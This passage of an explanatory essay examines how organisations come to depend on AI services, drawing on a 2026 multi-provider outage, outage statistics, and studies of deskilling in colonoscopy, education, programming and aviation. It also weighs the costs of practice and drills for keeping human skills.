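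The researchers would mainly measure which tasks each team delegates, sorted by how much harm a failure would do. If the failover groups handed over more of their court documents than the comparison group did, that would support the first steps of the levee argument. If delegation grew equally in all four groups, something else would have to be the cause, such as cost. The researchers would also add up the harm from every failure, since a team could delegate more and still suffer less harm overall. They would vary how well the undo function works to test whether people respond to its quality or, as in the forecasting studies, only to having one.

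Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the share of work that teams delegate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two groups, the trial would need about 64 teams per group, or 256 across four groups.

The researchers could also measure dependence by switching off all AI for a day at the end of the year and counting how much of its normal work each team completes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills for a similar purpose. The researchers could then take the failover away from half the teams that had one. If those teams went back to delegating as little as the comparison group, their extra reliance was easy to reverse.

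A survey would be a cheaper way to start. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for risk compensation by asking how likely they would be to take a risky option, with and without a new rule that makes it safer. Researchers could similarly ask managers whether they would delegate court documents to AI if they had one provider or two, though people don't always do what they say they would.

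AI companies could run part of the experiment on a much larger scale. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans before business plans, so the early and late groups were different kinds of customers. If it had instead made auto mode the default for randomly chosen accounts for the first two months, it could have compared how much the two groups delegated and how often something went wrong in each. It would still have learned little about competition. If firms with a fallback undercut firms without one, the effect would appear across a whole market, so researchers would have to assign fallbacks to entire cities or industries to measure it.

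## Whether people can take the work back, and what keeps them able to

A hospital that delegates more because it has a fallback becomes dependent only if its staff can no longer do the work themselves. Nobody has run an experiment to see how often that happens, but AI services have unplanned outages fairly often, and each one gives some idea of what people do when they suddenly lose the AI.

### The morning three services failed

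On the morning of 3 September 2026, Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. According to Xinhua, each company later gave a cause for its own outage, though nobody has confirmed a common cause.

| Service | Time of the disruption (GMT) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:26 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
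| Grok | from about 13:30, for 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

The failures affected tools for work as well as chatbots. OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed along with ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude Code also failed, as did the connection that other companies' software uses to reach Anthropic's models. Cornelißen lists seven Claude models that had errors, so switching from one to another might not have helped. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported problems, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

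Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. That matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's outage, so it includes time after the routing error had ended. If OpenAI's disruption is limited to the routing error, the overlap was 34 minutes.

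A translation agency that used Claude, with ChatGPT and then Grok as backups, might have had no AI that morning despite paying for all three. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were also relying on the Memphis centre. A firm can therefore pay two AI companies without knowing that both depend on the same building.

Two providers would sometimes fail together even if they shared nothing. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. Anthropic's add up to 838 hours and OpenAI's to 887, so each company had some kind of disruption a little over 5% of the time. If the two companies' disruptions were unrelated, they would have overlapped about 0.3% of the time, or roughly 46 hours in 22 months. Many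 of the disruptions were partial, so a firm using both providers would probably have lost fewer hours than that.

Companies leave out the cause in 95% of their status reports. In the rest, Wu traced 27% of the disruptions to cloud services the AI company relied on and 19% to more demand than it could handle. Either kind could spread from one provider to another, because two AI companies may rent from the same cloud, and because when one company fails, thousands of failovers could send their work to the other at once and overload it.

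A model that runs on a firm's own computers avoids most of this. Cornelißen considers it the most independent backup and argues that even a weaker model can handle most everyday work. He also advises firms to keep the choice of provider in a settings file. Changing a setting takes minutes, but changing the program itself could take half a day, and the outage may be over by then.

### Counting the bad days

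Ookla, a company that measures internet services, has counted the days on which US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the combined totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A date on which two services passed the threshold counts twice.

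The increase was probably smaller than it looks. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, and hardly anyone reported problems with it in early 2025, when it had far fewer users. Ookla's "usual number" is the median for the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026, so those quiet early months lower it and make busy later days look extreme. The other three services had 12 bad days between them in early 2026, at least twice as many as a year before but far fewer than eight times as many. ChatGPT's typical number of daily reports fell between April 2025 and April 2026.

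In 2026, AI services still went down often enough to remind users that they could fail, much as regular floods remind people living beside a river of the risk. But an outage of an hour or two gives users little practice in working without AI.

### What happens to the work

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return in late April. An early draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered.

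The final version does not support that figure. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used a much larger sample, over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the ban and the four after. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, with a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones did more and better work. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two days of the ban, and the effect then shrank.

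Before Italy banned it, ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research from that period in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so programmers had had little time to lose their skills. They could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, or get around the ban with software that hid their location. The ban is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a country lost all of today's far better AI.

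Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. That measures what investors thought the firms were worth, not how much work they did.

Wu's study of more recent outages is better suited to the question. It follows people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could see how an outage affected each.

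On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to a third below normal. Two days later it was again a third below normal, perhaps because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development. The day after that, releases were 23% above normal, but the rise was not statistically significant. Over all four days, releases were about 15% below normal, which was only just significant. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. The same people also released other kinds of software at their normal rate, which makes it less likely that something besides the outage caused the drop.

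This is good evidence that some developers had come to rely on AI to write and test code. It can't show whether they were unable to do it by hand, because they may have reasonably chosen to wait if they expected the AI back by evening. Share trading also falls during ChatGPT outages, most of all in companies that have just released news, so some investors may be waiting too. It would take an outage of several months to show whether people can manage without AI, because a short one shows only that they prefer to work with it.

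People can also keep what they learn from using AI. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it how to handle calls better.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They put tasks off, accepted lower standards and found ordinary web searches surprisingly hard. Some worked overtime because they had forgotten how long things took. One, a junior programmer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

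Participants also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own. Some who asked colleagues for help found them more useful than the AI. Normally they avoided asking people for fear of being a burden, and one preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok for another opinion, a small example of how a second AI provider could replace human help. But Oh and colleagues chose people who already scored high for dependence, relied on self-reports, and did not test whether participants' skills had declined.

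### Skills people lose and skills they never learn

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using it. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

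Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative drop of 21%. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by beginners failing to learn. If the AI caused it, about three months of using AI for some patients made these doctors noticeably worse at finding growths in the patients they examined without it.

Using AI may not have caused all of the 21% drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients examined before and after may have differed. The clinics also did about three-quarters more colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The drop is large and important enough to justify a randomized trial.

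*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some classes practised with GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam they took alone. Students with the tutor version did even better on the practice problems and about as well as the no-AI group on the exam.

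Programmers can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete tasks with programming tools that were new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. The group with the AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who used the AI to explain things scored higher than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

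In both trials people failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they had. For an organisation the result could be the same after some years. If a translation agency's new recruits never learn to translate a contract by hand, the agency loses that ability as its older staff retire, even if nobody has forgotten how.

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed.

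Park and colleagues draw the same distinction and cite *Flying the needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, to support the claim that pilots keep their manual skills, but that paper's full title says that automation *erodes* fine motor skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots hand-fly a landing approach in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more than total experience, and long-haul pilots, who fly by hand least often, did worse than short-haul pilots. Manual skills also fade, though they may last longer than mental ones.

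Park and colleagues estimated rates of forgetting from several such results. The last column below extrapolates from their rates to how long it would take someone who delegates all of the work to lose half of a skill.

| Skill | Decline used | Over what period | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% | 4 sessions | 15 sessions |
| Finding growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | about 8 months |
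| Finding the way without GPS | 30% | 3 years | about 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 20 years | about 29 years |

Only the colonoscopy figure comes close to measuring how much of an existing skill people lost. The students had not yet learned the material, so their figure doesn't measure forgetting. The GPS figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, in a study that retested just 13 people. Park and colleagues treated a report that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks as a 38% fall in average ability. That would be right only if the pilots who failed had lost the skill completely and the others had lost none of it. Still, the table suggests that people could lose skills at very different speeds in different kinds of work, so a practice schedule that suits pilots may be far too light for doctors.

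### Whether lost skills come back

Little is known about whether people recover skills they have lost to AI. Budzyń and colleagues did not take the AI away and see whether the doctors' detection rate rose again. The students in Turkey sat their exams straight after practising, and the programmers took only one quiz, so neither study tracked recovery. No study seems to have found people who lost a skill to AI, tried to get it back and failed, but researchers have hardly looked, so this is weak evidence that people can recover.

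Older research gives some reason for optimism. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments on his own memory in the 1880s that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies is unlikely to have to start from scratch. An experienced translator might regain full speed within weeks of working by hand, though that is a guess.

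Park and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They write that a society that delegates a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. The estimate comes from their model, in which people with almost no ability learn extremely slowly. At the learning rate they fitted to school maths scores, average ability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to half if nobody used AI.

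The same equation implies that people learning maths for the first time would also need about 350 years. Schools teach it in about ten, so the model's estimate of how long recovery takes is not credible. The model is probably still right that the last stretch of a decline is the hardest to reverse.

Park and colleagues also suggest that the Turkish trial supports their prediction. They say that students with the tutor "recovered fully" and those with ordinary GPT-4 had lasting deficits. The trial can't show recovery or lasting deficits, because nobody retested the students later.

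Raising the model's relearning constant from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from about 78 steps to 28. Park and colleagues take the low value to represent an institution that has lost a skill, and the high value to represent a person who still remembers some of it. They recommend protecting training programmes, written procedures and apprenticeships because these let a new generation learn what the last one forgot.

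For an organisation, recovery also depends on whether there is anyone to hire. The translation agency could rebuild its team fairly quickly if it were the only agency that had cut staff, because translators elsewhere would be looking for work. If every agency had done the same for ten years, there would be few experienced translators to recruit and few to teach beginners. Studies that test individuals for a few weeks can't detect this industry-wide loss of skilled people.

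### Practice that somebody has tested

The best-tested remedy is to change what the AI does. In the Turkish trial, an AI that gave hints avoided the loss that came with one that gave answers. This took some effort, because teachers had to supply the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem. Hints also suit learning better than ordinary work. A translation agency with a deadline needs a finished contract, and it would lose most of the time saved if the AI only hinted at how to translate each clause.

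Aviation has the longest experience of deliberate practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued safety alerts with recommendations on manual flying in 2013 and 2017, but airlines don't have to follow them. Pilots with more recent practice have been found to fly better, which supports the recommendations but doesn't show how much difference the alerts made. Pilots who fly more by hand may also be the ones who enjoy it and are good at it.

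Pilots can also practise in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. Many other professions have nothing as good. A hospital could build a realistic exercise from last month's appointments, but it is harder to simulate a distressed patient phoning about a cancelled operation.

### Practice that exists mainly in simulations

Park and colleagues also simulated rules looser and stricter than the one requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI. The AI in these runs had a capability of 0.9 and was down 5% of the time.

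| Share of work reserved for people | Average human ability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

If the model is right, reserving 20% of the work, or one day a week, would still leave people with less than a third of full ability. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for resilience, and only the rule that reserves 40% of the work exceeds it. One day a week would therefore be a good start, but people would still be far from able to take over.

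The model is least reliable on this point because nobody has tried the rule in a real workplace for long enough to measure the result. Practice may work better than the model assumes, particularly if people spend the time on their hardest tasks instead of a random fifth of their work. It may also work worse, because staff who know the AI will be back tomorrow could leave difficult jobs until then, as some participants in Oh and colleagues' diary study did.

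### What practice costs

Park and colleagues assume that people are about 20% less productive on days without AI. One such day in a five-day week would then reduce the week's output by only about 4%. The actual loss depends on how much the AI adds to people's output.

When the translation agency could still do 40% of its work by hand, practising without AI one day a week would have reduced its total output by 12%. With only eight translators left, the same practice would reduce it by about 18%. The loss grows as dependence deepens, so an organisation that waits until it is worried will find practice harder to sustain.

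In medicine, having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills can harm patients. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people a year and finds growths in 30% of them with AI and 25% without. If its doctors did one examination in five without AI, they would miss growths in about ten more people a year. Suppose also that without this practice their unaided detection rate would fall from 25% to 20%. If the AI is down for 2% of examinations, the practice would prevent one missed case a year, compared with the ten it would cause.

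With these invented figures, practising on real patients would do more good than harm only if the AI were unavailable about a fifth of the time. The calculation leaves out two things that could change this result. A doctor who stays in practice may also catch growths that the AI misses, which would help patients even when the AI is working. And a clinic that lost its AI for a year would have many patients to examine without it. Even so, the calculation shows that keeping people in practice can harm patients, and that occasional short outages are not enough to justify it.

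The clinic could reduce the harm by having doctors practise on recordings, or by asking them for their own opinion before they see the AI's. Asking for the doctor's opinion first would add a few minutes to reading an X-ray but cause no missed cases, because the patient still gets the benefit of both opinions. It is harder during a colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to examine the same stretch of bowel twice.

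### Drills show whether the fallback works

Unlike regular practice, a drill mainly measures what people can do. A hospital that held its 72-hour scheduling test once a year would spend less than 1% of the year on it, far below even the 10% in Park and colleagues' simulation. That is unlikely to maintain anyone's skills, but like Google's planned outages of Chubby, it would expose dependence that nobody had noticed.

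Testing a failover can be much simpler. Ticong recommends removing the main AI model from a task for a while and checking whether staff can finish it with the backup. If they have to ask for new access, rewrite their instructions or wait for an engineer, the backup isn't ready to use.

That test would not have helped on 3 September, when the backups were down too. A firm would have had to switch off *all* of its AI to find out whether people could have carried on, which is more disruptive. The disruption also depends on whether the organisation can stop work safely. In a chemical plant, separate safety systems can shut down a unit within seconds without any AI, so operators can practise working without it, knowing they can always stop. A hospital can't stop treating the patients it already has, so it would be wise to start with one clinic, on an ordinary weekday, with the AI ready to take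 over again.

Little direct evidence supports any of this. Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that hold AI drills cope better with a real outage than similar ones that don't. But a drill needs less justification than a day a week without AI, because it takes much less time and managers learn something useful from it even if it doesn't improve anyone's skills.

An organisation also needn't preserve every skill. One researcher in Oh and colleagues' study decided after four days without AI that learning to program was not worth her time, because her job was research. In a two-skill version of Park and colleagues' model, people's total ability rose slightly when AI took over one skill and they spent the freed time on the other. The gain vanished once AI was good at both, because people then lost both.

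After the September outages, Cornelißen advised spending an hour working out which tasks stop when the AI does and which only become unpleasant. A hospital might decide that it can do without AI-written letters for a week but must be able to schedule urgent operations at any time. It could then let its staff forget how to write the letters and have two or three of them practise scheduling without AI every week, which would take far less effort than keeping everyone able to do everything.
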